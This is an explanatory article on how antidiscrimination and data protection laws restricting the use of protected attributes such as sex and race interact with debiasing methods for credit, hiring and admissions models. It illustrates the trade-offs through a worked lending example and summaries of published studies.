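# Protected attributes in AI: laws that restrict their use and debiasing methods that need them

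## The two demands and the six ways of using a protected attribute

Antidiscrimination laws forbid employers, lenders and public bodies from treating people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or religion. Lawyers call these protected attributes, and the list varies by country and field. EU legislation covers sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, according to the Council of the EU's *Non-discrimination* page. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that Indian law protects people against caste discrimination but lacks specific safeguards for age. Legislators wrote these laws with human decision-makers in mind, but statistical models now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a fraud inspection. Researchers who study these models repeatedly find that checking whether a model discriminates, and often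 making it discriminate less, requires using the attribute that the law seems to forbid using.

Written out as an argument, the difficulty runs:

1. Reducing a model's discrimination requires using the protected attribute.
2. The law forbids using the protected attribute.
3. Therefore the law forbids reducing the model's discrimination.

Each premise of this argument has good support, although the conclusion would be a strange result for antidiscrimination law to produce. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) describes a consensus among machine-learning researchers that the best remedy for a biased model starts from awareness of protected groups. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) gives the example of a bank whose model rejects mortgage applicants of one ethnicity far more often than others, though nobody planned it. To test for this, the developer must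 know the applicants' ethnicity. Deleting ethnicity from the model's inputs does not help, because a postcode may be a proxy, a permitted variable that carries much of the same information.

As for the second premise, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, read EU law as requiring decision-makers to keep protected characteristics out of every decision it covers. Ho and Xiang warn that US law may prohibit the leading techniques for correcting bias. In Europe, data protection is a further obstacle, because providers should audit high-risk AI systems for discrimination, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in most cases prohibits them from collecting sensitive personal data. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) lists this tension among the field's open challenges.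 Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024), in *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, describe a "direct clash" between the two bodies of law.

The argument fails because "using" means different things in its two premises. The bank's developer collects ethnicity and counts refusals, but this does not change the decision any applicant receives. The rule that Weerts and colleagues describe concerns the decision itself. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that much of the technical literature confuses the two meanings, often equating the US legal wrong of disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable. Distinguishing them takes a little knowledge of how models work and of what the law prohibits.

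### Models, training and thresholds

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a person, called features (x), and returns an estimate, p̂(x), of something nobody knows yet. A lender's model might take income, postcode and employment history and return the probability that the applicant will repay. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes such a model as the set of correlations that a computer has found in data. A model is attribute-blind if its makers build and run it without the protected attribute, and attribute-aware if they use the attribute at any stage. Which stage they use it at matters a great deal.

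Training produces the rule. The developer supplies examples with known answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and a procedure adjusts the rule until its estimates fit those answers as closely as it can make them. The examples may reflect past prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school used admission files from earlier years to build a program for sorting applications, and the program continued to disfavour women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had. Developers can also add goals besides a good fit, such as keeping the estimates similar for men and women.

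The lender uses a decision threshold t to act on the estimate, approving an applicant if p̂(x) is at least t and refusing otherwise. The right t depends on how much the lender earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. A lender that earns 22 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 78 on each default breaks even when the chance of repayment is 78%. A lender can change the threshold without changing the model, either for everybody or for one group only.

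### The lending example

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. The lender can observe only each applicant's sex and whether their unbroken employment record is short or long. The lender knows from past loans how often each kind of applicant repays.

| | Short record | Long record | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 people, 60% repay (12) | 80 people, 90% repay (72) | 100 people, 84% repay |
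| Women | 60 people, 80% repay (48) | 40 people, 90% repay (36) | 100 people, 84% repay |

The lender approves anyone whose predicted repayment is at least 78%.

Men and women are equally good borrowers overall, but the length of an employment record predicts repayment less strongly for women. Repayment is 30 points higher with a long record than with a short one among men, and only 10 points higher among women. One possible reason is that many of the women have returned from a career break, which is weak evidence about their reliability, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. A model that uses only the employment record treats men's and women's short records the same, and it approves twice as many men as women.

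Ho and Xiang give a hiring example with the same structure. A technology company predicts job performance partly from how many optional computer science courses candidates took. Minority students have taken far fewer, in part because they felt alienated in the curriculum, so the count predicts performance well for majority candidates but hardly at all for minority candidates. If the company weights the count heavily, it will reject many minority candidates who would have done the job well.

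### What the law forbids

US law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The Congressional Research Service, in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), ties it to intent. It includes decisions based openly on the attribute and the deliberate use of a proxy, such as literacy tests for voters, an example from Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley's *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent. Some federal statutes allow disparate-impact claims, but the Constitution does not.

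"Intent" is an awkward word here because a model has no motives. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab describes an extreme case in which a bank wants to predict its customers' incomes and knows only their gender. The most accurate model then predicts the average male income for every man and the average female income for every woman. If the bank lends based on those predictions, it treats men and women differently because it sought accuracy, without any ill will.

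The EU counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on a protected ground, as when a firm declares that it will not hire people of a certain ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits excludes most women without mentioning sex.

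The American and European pairs do not match exactly. Weerts and colleagues point out that direct discrimination requires no intent, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment. Under EU law, a lender can defend unequal effects with a good enough reason, but can defend direct discrimination only in a few listed cases.

The tension between the two demands begins within antidiscrimination law itself. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, trace it to two motives. On the anti-classification view, sorting people by a protected attribute is itself wrong. On the anti-subordination view, the law exists to break down hierarchies between groups, even if that requires treating people unequally. They add that US law protects white people as well as Black people, and men as well as women. A lender that favoured women to close a gap could therefore face a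 claim from a man.

Data protection law applies earlier, to the information itself. Under the GDPR, an organisation must name its purpose before it collects personal data and may collect no more than that purpose requires. The GDPR bans the processing of special-category data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, with some exceptions. One exception is the person's explicit consent, which is often impractical to get from everyone in a data set. Another, in the EU's AI Act, concerns the detection and correction of bias. Van Bekkum counts four of the six protected grounds in EU law as special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two, sex and age, are not special categories. The ban would not stop the lender in the example from asking applicants their sex, but it would apply if the two groups were ethnic ones.

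### Six uses

"Using a protected attribute" can mean any of the following.

1. Collecting or inferring it. The lender adds a question about sex to its application form, or estimates each applicant's sex from other data. The attribute in a data set is only a representation of a legal category, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) makes the point that it may be absent, inferred or present only through a proxy.

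2. Measuring outcomes by group. The lender counts how many men and how many women its model approves. If q_a is the approval rate of the better-off group and q_b that of the other, two common measures are the difference q_a − q_b and the ratio q_b/q_a. A lender can also compare only those applicants who would in fact repay. Van Bekkum's example is a public agency that looks for fraud among students with grants, using their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. All three look neutral. To learn whether they stand in for ethnicity, the agency has to try predicting ethnicity from them, and for that it needs to know the students' ethnicity.

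3. Using it in training. The developer lets the attribute shape the rule but gives the finished model no access to it. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, rebalanced a lender's training data so that the sexes carried more equal weight. Another way is to penalise the training procedure for every difference it creates between the approval rates of men and women.

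4. Choosing between finished models by their group results. The lender trains a number of blind models with different technical settings, finds several that predict repayment about equally well, and puts into service the one with the smallest gap between men and women. Kelley and colleagues did something close to this when they took gender into account in selecting such settings. Lawyers would call the chosen model a less discriminatory alternative: it serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller gap.

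5. Using it to decide on a person. The lender feeds sex into the model as a feature, or applies one threshold to men and another to women. Ho and Xiang describe a method that sets separate credit-score cutoffs for two groups, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Two applicants with identical records can then get different answers because one is a man and the other a woman.

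6. Representing it inside the model. A neural network encodes concepts as patterns of internal activity, and a language model trained on ordinary text will form a pattern for race although nobody ever gave it a column with that label. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, intervened on such patterns. They made a version of the language model Llama 3 process the words "black" and "white" as words about race, where it had tended to process them as colours, and its stereotyped word associations became less frequent.

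Engineers usually sort debiasing methods differently, by whether they change the data, the learning objective or the finished model's predictions. That helps in building systems, but it hides the distinction that matters most in law: changing the data or the objective uses the protected attribute in training, while adjusting predictions by group uses it to make decisions about people.

Legislators sometimes distinguish between these uses themselves. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) sorts the rules that lenders face around the world into three regimes. The first allows lenders to collect gender and use it in their models. The second allows them to collect it but not to use it in the models that screen individual applicants. The third forbids both collection and use. A lender under the second regime may still measure its approvals by gender,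 but a lender under the third can at best do so by guessing applicants' gender.

The argument fails once the uses are separated, because its two premises mainly concern different uses. Van Bekkum's case for the first premise is based on collecting and measuring. The rules behind the second, on disparate treatment and direct discrimination, mainly target decisions about particular people. It is logically possible for a lender to count its approvals by sex, switch to a fairer blind model and never look at an applicant's sex when it decides, though the law may not always allow this.

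Some of the conflict is still real. Measuring, training and choosing all require the attribute or an estimate of it, so a ban on collection can block them even where no rule against discrimination would. An attribute used only in training can also affect decisions. If the permitted features together reveal an applicant's sex, a model trained with data on sex can infer it from them and treat men and women differently without receiving sex as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that openly takes sex as an input.

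## Why leaving the attribute out does not remove discrimination

The simplest way to try to make a model fair is to delete the protected attribute from its inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. A lender that does this can promise that two applicants who differ only in sex will get the same answer, and anyone with a list of the model's inputs can check the promise. Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy* that a loan officer who meets applicants in person can't guarantee this, because the officer has already seen who they are.

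INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* recounts how critics accused Goldman Sachs in 2019 of discriminating against women with its Apple Card. The company had refused a woman a higher credit limit although her credit record was better than her husband's, and it gave him a limit 20 times hers. Goldman replied that it did not know customers' gender or marital status, and New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law. One couple's credit limits do not prove a pattern of discrimination, but a model can produce worse results for women without receiving anyone's sex, so Goldman's reply does not rule out such a pattern.

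Researchers disagree about how to define fairness, but *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a consensus that blinding a model to race or sex will not prevent discriminatory effects. It adds that discarding this information makes bias harder to detect. Partnership on AI's *Crucial Yet Overlooked* calls leaving the attribute out, or "unawareness", a naive approach that can even increase bias. Unawareness fails because other variables can reveal the attribute, and because the same variable can mean different things in different groups.

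### Proxies carry the attribute back in

Gillis simulated a mortgage lender to test how much a model can still learn about applicants when race is excluded. She took Boston-area mortgage applications, each with more than 40 variables, and added simulated default rates. She trained the model on 2,000 applications and applied it to 2,000 others. It predicted higher default risks for minority applicants as a group than for white applicants.

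Gillis also tried to predict age and marital status, which US lending law protects, from everything else in the file. Statisticians often score such predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the prediction ranks two random people, one from each group, in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Her predictions scored 0.84 for whether an applicant was above the area's median age and 0.90 for marital status. The employment record in the lending example has an AUC of 0.70 as a proxy for sex, because 60 of the 100 women have a short record and only 20 of the 100 men do.

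Proxies are not always strong, and how much the permitted variables reveal about a protected attribute differs from one data set to the next. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict gender from the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and scored no higher than 0.65, even with age and marital status among the variables. They regard this as proof that gender leaks into credit models, but it is weak evidence of harm. A score of 0.65 is closer to guessing than to certainty, and their models produced nearly equal outcomes for men and women on three standard measures.

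Even a strong proxy affects a model only if it helps the model predict. Training gives weight to whatever improves the fit to past outcomes, so a combination of variables that reveals sex will gain weight if sex was correlated with those outcomes. It was at Amazon, which trained a recruiting model on data about its employees, most of whom were men. Amazon removed names and gender, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, the model still discriminated against women. Amazon caught the problem before using the model on real applicants because it still had gender data to check the results against.

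Deleting the proxies too does not fully solve the problem. When Gillis removed race and the ten variables that correlated most strongly with it, the gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing came from having fewer variables, which pushed everybody's predictions closer together. Variables that reveal little about race one at a time can reveal a good deal in combination, so a list of forbidden proxies will always be incomplete. Deleting proxies also removes legitimate information. A postcode, the standard example of a proxy for race, also reflects the local housing market, which affects whether people default on mortgages.

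Better data will solve the problem only in some cases. If race predicts default only because it stands in for wealth, which the lender cannot observe, a lender that obtains good data on wealth no longer needs race. But some attributes may affect the outcome directly, as age may affect future income. Gillis argues that in those cases, richer data only make the attribute easier to reconstruct, until a model that excludes it hardly differs from one that includes it.

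### The same variable can mean different things

Leaving the attribute out can also fail to remove discrimination when proxies for it are weak. Without the attribute, a model has to interpret each variable the same way for everyone, which may be wrong for one of the groups.

In the lending example, 20 men and 60 women have short employment records, and 60 of these 80 applicants would repay. The best prediction a blind model can make for a short record is therefore 75%. This is below the lender's threshold of 78%, so the lender refuses all 80 applicants. A model that also has sex as an input can predict 60% for the men and 80% for the women, so the lender approves the women.

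| | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a short record | 75% for everyone | 60% for men, 80% for women |
| Prediction for a long record | 90% for everyone | 90% for everyone |
| Men approved | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Women approved | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Women refused who would have repaid | 48 | 0 |
| Men refused who would have repaid | 12 | 12 |
| Lender's profit | $1,440 | $1,560 |

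The aware model approves more women and no fewer men, and it earns the lender slightly more. But when a man and a woman have the same short record, it approves her and refuses him solely because of their sex. Twelve of the 20 refused men would have repaid, and they have no way to show it. The gap in approval rates also reverses, from 40 points in men's favour to 20 points in women's.

A short formula gives the size of the blind model's mistake. Write p_m(x) and p_w(x) for the true repayment rates of men and women with record x, and s_m(x) and s_w(x) for the shares of men and women among the people with that record. The blind prediction is the weighted average

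p̂(x) = s_m(x) · p_m(x) + s_w(x) · p_w(x).

For a short record this gives 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 80% = 75%. Subtracting the women's true rate leaves

p̂(x) − p_w(x) = s_m(x) · (p_m(x) − p_w(x)),

which is 0.25 × (60 − 80), or −5 points. The corresponding error for men is +15 points. Five points are enough to put every woman with a short record on the wrong side of the threshold.

The error is zero if men and women with the same record repay equally often, because sex then adds no information. It is also zero if the permitted variables reveal sex completely. Suppose the application form asked about maternity leave, and every woman with a short record had taken some. A blind model could then separate the 60 women from the 20 men and would make the same predictions as the aware model. Stronger proxies make a blind model less likely to misjudge a group by averaging it with another, but they also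 bring it closer to using sex directly.

Averaging distorts predictions most for a group that is rare among past borrowers. If the lender's data included four times as many men, with the same repayment rates, the blind prediction for a short record would fall from 75% to about 69%, further from the women's true 80%. Gillis expects the same with race in US lending, where white applicants are the large majority in most data, so their patterns determine the weights.

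Gillis illustrates this with an invented case in which people of high ability default less often and high ability is equally common in all groups. The lender cannot observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead. Minority applicants face discrimination in college admissions, so not having attended college is a weaker sign of low ability for them. A model that used only college attendance predicted higher default risks for minority borrowers. When Gillis added race, the predictions for the two groups moved closer together.

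### Evidence from admissions and lending

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this reasoning into a general rule for building models, which separates the estimate from the decision. Under this rule, a college should estimate each applicant's prospects as accurately as it can, using race as an input if it improves the estimate. If the college also wants a more diverse class, it should set different thresholds for different groups without changing the estimates. In their empirical example of college admissions, including race could increase both equity and efficiency.

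The lending example shows how loans to women and repayment can rise together. Suppose the lender makes 60 more loans than its threshold allows. The blind model ranks all 80 short records equally, so the lender picks 60 at random. On average, it lends to 45 women and 15 men, and 45 of the 60 repay. With the aware model, it picks the 60 women among the 80, and 48 repay.

*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) tested how far an applicant's rank depends on chance by retraining the same ranking model on different random samples of the same data. At most 9% of applicants were in the top fifth every time. Removing race made the outcome depend more on chance for most applicants, an effect that a comparison of group averages would miss. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, modelled US admissions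 decisions from 2012 to 2020 and found that the effect of race-blind policies varies with how selective a college is, so a result from one set of colleges may not hold for another.

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley and colleagues used the records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international fintech lender, to test the effect of gender in models trained under different countries' rules. Leaving gender out increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profits by about 0.25%, according to a co-author writing in INSEAD Knowledge. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, access to gender would have lowered women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. The invented lender above shows the same pattern.

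In logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, leaving out gender directly distorted the weights on the other variables. In the machine learning models, it caused damage earlier, when developers built new variables from the raw data and kept the ones that improved predictions. Some variables were useful only in combination with gender, so developers without gender data dropped them and lost the information they contained. Even so, Kelley and colleagues found that the machine learning models discriminated less than logistic regression did.

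The figure of 2.8 needs careful interpretation because it rests on one measure, positive predictive value, which is the share of approved applicants who repay. A gap between the sexes on this measure suggests that the lender has held one of them to a stricter standard. In the lending example, the measure would not detect the problem. Under the blind model, 90% of approved men and 90% of approved women repay, so there is no gap, even though the lender has rejected 48 women who would have repaid. Under the aware model, 90% of approved men and 84% of approved women repay, so a gap appears.

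### A real lender, audited

Gillis and Kelley and colleagues simulated their lenders' decisions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a real company, a large US fintech platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement and without race or gender as inputs. The platform gave them every variable in its model and the repayment history of 79,251 loans from 2019. It had estimated borrowers' gender from their names, and their race from their names and where they lived.

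Their test compares the profits on loans to different groups. A lender that judges risk accurately should earn about the same on loans to every group, because riskier borrowers pay higher interest. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has been charging that group too much for its risk. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So women were paying too much for their risk, which fits the earlier studies, but Black borrowers were paying too little.

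Coots and colleagues traced both gaps to the model's blindness to race and gender. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so they trained a blind model on the same variables. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. A second model, with race and gender as inputs, corrected both errors. It would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower men's by 0.5. It would also lower Black borrowers' approval rate by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would miss the blind model's errors.

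This result contradicts the optimistic argument for awareness, that adding the attribute helps whichever group is worse off. On this platform, leaving out race acted as a hidden subsidy for Black borrowers. Removing that subsidy would bring prices into line with risk, but whether that would be fair depends on the definition of fairness. The extra risk may itself come from disadvantage. One possible explanation that Coots and colleagues offer is that some borrowers have fewer relatives and friends who can help them through a bad month. If so, an accurate model would charge those borrowers more for having less support.

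The audit covers one lender and relies on inferred race and gender. But Coots and colleagues point to other research that found the same two errors in ordinary credit scores, so the platform is probably not an isolated case. Blind pricing has not ended racial gaps in the market either. A study of US mortgages from 2018 to 2023, summarised by Gies College of Business (2025), compared five types of lender, including fintech companies, and found that none uniformly eliminated the disadvantages of minority borrowers. Such gaps can reflect differences in risk as well as discrimination.

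### When adding the attribute does harm

Medicine provides the best-known case in which using a protected attribute hurt the group concerned. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out. An equation that US laboratories adopted after 2009 also used age, sex and race, and it multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same level of kidney function. As in the lending example, the same measurement meant different things for different groups. But a higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so patients who receive one are treated later. US patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. If the estimate was 18 before the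 adjustment for race, a white patient qualified but a Black patient did not, because the multiplier raised it to almost 21.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that does not use race. Inker and colleagues, who published it that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that the old equation had overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of about 4 units and was nearly right for everyone else. The new equation underestimates Black patients' function by about 4 units and overestimates other people's by about 4, so the two groups' errors are further apart than before. The direction of the error matters more to a Black patient, because it now tends to bring treatment forward instead of delaying it.

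Awareness also cannot correct biased outcome data, and it can make their effect much worse. Suppose that the lender's staff had wrongly recorded a quarter of the women's repaid loans as defaults. The recorded repayment rates would be 60% for women with short records and 67.5% for women with long ones, when the true rates are 80% and 90%. The aware model would put every woman below the 78% threshold, so the lender would approve none of them. The blind model would still approve 40 women, because it would combine the false data on women with long records and the accurate data on men with long records, giving an average repayment rate of 82.5%.

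The protection disappears if the other variables reveal who is a woman, since the blind model can then learn the false pattern too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) reports experiments of this kind on seven data sets, including credit records, employment records and medical images. The researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed favourable outcomes in that group to unfavourable ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker, then tested the models on unaltered data. False outcomes combined with proxies could do far more harm than a shortage of examples from the group, although researchers more often blame the shortage. Amazon's recruiting model had both a skewed record of success and résumés that revealed applicants' gender.

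A lender that knew exactly how its files were wrong could correct for the error. Dividing the women's predicted rates by 0.75 gives back the true 80% and 90%. This correction leaves the trained model unchanged, but the lender needs to know which applicants are women. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues against the prevailing view that biased data should change how developers train an algorithm. In practice, lenders rarely know the size of the bias, and they never see whether the people they refused would have repaid. If the lender had always turned away women with short records, it would have no evidence that 80% of them are good borrowers, and adding sex to the model would not supply any.

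Including a protected attribute helps a disadvantaged group only under certain conditions. Group membership must add predictive information that the permitted variables lack, and the blind model must overestimate the group's risk, as it did for women on the fintech platform but not for Black borrowers. The outcome data must be about equally accurate for both groups, or the lender must know how they are wrong. There must also be enough past cases from the group to learn from. In one version of Gillis's simulation, a model with race as an input predicted that white borrowers were less likely to default, so including race would probably have widened the gap. She concludes that nobody can say in advance which effect including the attribute will have. A lender has to train the model with and without it and compare the results by group, which requires data on the attribute even if the lender ends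 up using the blind model.

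## Methods that use the attribute to build a model but not to decide

A lender that compares models by group already has data on sex, which it can also use to build a better model. Several methods do this without giving the finished model an applicant's sex. Lipton and colleagues call those that use the attribute in training "disparate learning processes". Like a fully blind model, the finished model gives the same answer to a man and a woman with identical records, but its developer has been able to use the data on sex to try to narrow the gap between the groups.

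All of these methods require the lender to collect or infer sex (use 1). To check whether they worked, the lender must also measure approvals by sex (use 2). Reweighting, fairness penalties and averaging out also use sex in training (use 3), while a search among finished models uses it only to choose between them (use 4). Separate thresholds for men and women, by contrast, require each applicant's sex at the time of the decision (use 5).

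### Changing the data or the objective

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. In the best-known version, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, an example from group s with outcome y receives the weight

w(s, y) = P(s) · P(y) / P(s, y),

where P is a share of the training data. If women who repaid are rarer than they would be if sex and repayment were unrelated, each of them gets a weight above 1. In the weighted data, sex no longer predicts repayment.

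This formula does not help the lender in the example. Men and women both repay 84% of the time, so every weight is 1. The problem is that a short employment record predicts repayment differently for men and women, which overall repayment rates do not show. The lender could instead count every woman k times. The predicted repayment rate for a short record is then (12 + 48k) / (20 + 60k), which reaches the 78% threshold when k is 3. The lender now approves everybody, including the 20 men with short records, of whom only 60% repay, and its profit falls from $1,440 to $1,200.

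Kamiran and Calders also proposed changing the outcomes themselves, which they called massaging. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The developer trains an ordinary model and uses it to rank the examples. The developer then relabels the highest-scoring refusals or defaults in the disadvantaged group as successes, relabels the lowest-scoring successes in the other group as failures, and trains a new model on the altered data. This makes sense if the recorded outcomes were biased. If they were accurate, the new model's scores no longer estimate anyone's chance of repaying.

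A fairness penalty leaves the data alone and changes what the training procedure tries to minimise:

total loss = prediction error + λ · (men's average score − women's average score)².

When the penalty weight λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ narrows the gap but lowers accuracy somewhat. Developers can achieve much the same result with a constraint, by setting the largest gap they will accept and minimising the error within that limit. They penalise the gap in average scores because approval rates change only when somebody's score crosses the threshold, which makes them hard to train on.

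In the lending example, 80% of men and 40% of women have long records, so the gap in average scores is 0.4 times the difference between the scores for long and short records. The penalty can shrink the gap only by pulling those two scores together. With squared error as the measure of fit, the scores start at 90% and 75% and move towards 84%. When they reach 88% and 78%, the gap in average scores has shrunk from 6 points to 4, but the gap in approvals has dropped from 40 points to zero, because every applicant with a short record now clears the threshold. As with reweighting, the lender approves all 200 applicants and earns $1,200. It has closed the approval gap by giving less weight to the employment record, and it knows no more than before about which applicants with short records are good borrowers.

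### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method aimed specifically at proxies. The developer first trains a model with sex as an input, so that the model attributes to sex whatever sex itself predicts. To score an applicant, the lender calculates two predictions for that applicant's record, one as if for a man and one as if for a woman, and averages them by each group's share of all applicants:

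score(x) = π_m · p_m(x) + π_w · p_w(x).

The lender does not need to know which of the two the applicant is.

A blind model also averages over men and women, but it weights them by their shares among people with the same record. Three quarters of the applicants with short records are women, so a short record partly serves as a proxy for being a woman. Averaging out removes this proxy effect by using the same weights for every record, here half and half.

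Suppose, for example, that men repaid 90% of the time and women 70%, whatever their employment record. The record would be irrelevant once the lender knew an applicant's sex. A blind model would still score applicants with short records at 75% and those with long records at 83%, and the lender would refuse everyone with a short record. Averaging out sex would give every applicant 80%, so the lender would approve them all. Its profit would fall from $640 to $400, because the record had helped predict repayment only as a proxy for sex.

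With the example's real numbers, the blind score for a short record is also 75%, but for a different reason, and averaging out does not help. The new score for everyone with a short record is half of the men's 60% plus half of the women's 80%, or 70%. Long records stay at 90%. The lender still refuses the same 60 women, although 80% of them would repay. Their score is five points lower than before because the blind score gave more weight to the women's repayment rate, since most short records belong to women. Averaging out removes proxy effects, but it still gives everyone with the same record the same score, even when men and women with that record repay at different rates.

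Pope and Sydnor claim that their method removes proxy effects while predicting better than a ban on the contentious variables would. This matters for a variable like a postcode, because banning it removes legitimate information along with the proxy effect.

Adding another neutral variable might do what averaging out can't. Suppose the application form also asked whether people had stayed at least three years in their previous job. Among applicants with short records, 10 of the 20 men and 50 of the 60 women had. Of those who had, 90% repay, against 30% of those who hadn't, regardless of sex. (These figures still give 60% for the men and 80% for the women.) A blind model with both variables approves 90 men and 90 women and earns $2,160, more than the $1,560 earned by the model with sex as an input. The lender would need data on sex to notice that applicants with short records include two different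 kinds of borrower, but wouldn't need it to use the new variable in its decisions.

These numbers were invented to make the example work, and a real lender may have no such question to ask. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) mentions a real case, gross income, which can understate what older applicants can afford because it ignores differences in tax. A measure that accounts for untaxed income assesses them more accurately without asking anyone's age.

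### What separate thresholds achieve

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) takes the opposite approach. It leaves the trained model as it is and sets a separate cutoff for each group, so that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of approval in both. The blind lender approves 72 of the 84 men who would repay but only 36 of the 84 women who would. To match the men's rate, it could approve every woman with a long record and 45 of the 60 women with short ones. Those 60 women have identical scores, so it would have to choose among them at random. Gillis and colleagues object to random decisions in lending because a rejected applicant could apply again. A model with finer scores would rarely need random decisions.

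| Method | Score for a short record | Men approved | Women approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 75% | 80 | 40 | $1,440 |
| Women counted three times | 78% | 100 | 100 | $1,200 |
| Fairness penalty | 78% or more | 100 | 100 | $1,200 |
| Averaging out | 70% | 80 | 40 | $1,440 |
| Separate thresholds, equal chances for those who would repay | 75% | 80 | 85 | $1,530 |
| Separate thresholds, equal approval rates | 75% | 80 | 80 | $1,520 |
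| Blind model with the extra question | 90% or 30% | 90 | 90 | $2,160 |

Given the same information, separate thresholds equalise approval rates at a profit of $1,520, compared with $1,200 for the methods that hide sex at the decision. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any pair of approval rates, the most accurate rule ranks people by their true chance of success, given everything known about them, including group membership, and applies one threshold to each group. A rule without access to group membership can at best match that accuracy. The way to close a gap that loses the least accuracy is to approve the women who came closest to approval and refuse the men who were only just approved, which requires knowing each applicant's sex.

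The proof assumes that the lender knows those true chances. A lender whose records wrongly show women defaulting does not know them, and applying thresholds to its estimates would reproduce the error.

### Reordering people by irrelevant traits

The lender in the example has one variable to work with. A model with many variables has more ways to satisfy a fairness penalty, some of them strange. Lipton and colleagues generated data on 2,000 fictitious job candidates. In the data, past employers had hired only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring, though women tended to have longer hair. They then trained a model constrained to hire men and women at similar rates, without access to a candidate's sex when making the decision.

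The model nearly equalised the rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired. It also accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job. Separate thresholds for men and women would never do this, because they select the candidates with the best prospects first within each sex.

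Hair length is an unrealistic input for a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with data on about 9,000 real applicants to a computer science master's programme. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections before training. The applicants' other details predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The model trained under the constraint rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model would have admitted. Five of them were women whose country, interests and other details resembled those of the male applicants.

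Five women is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial. The constrained model also partly achieved its aim, raising women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, but it could go no higher. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and close to 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

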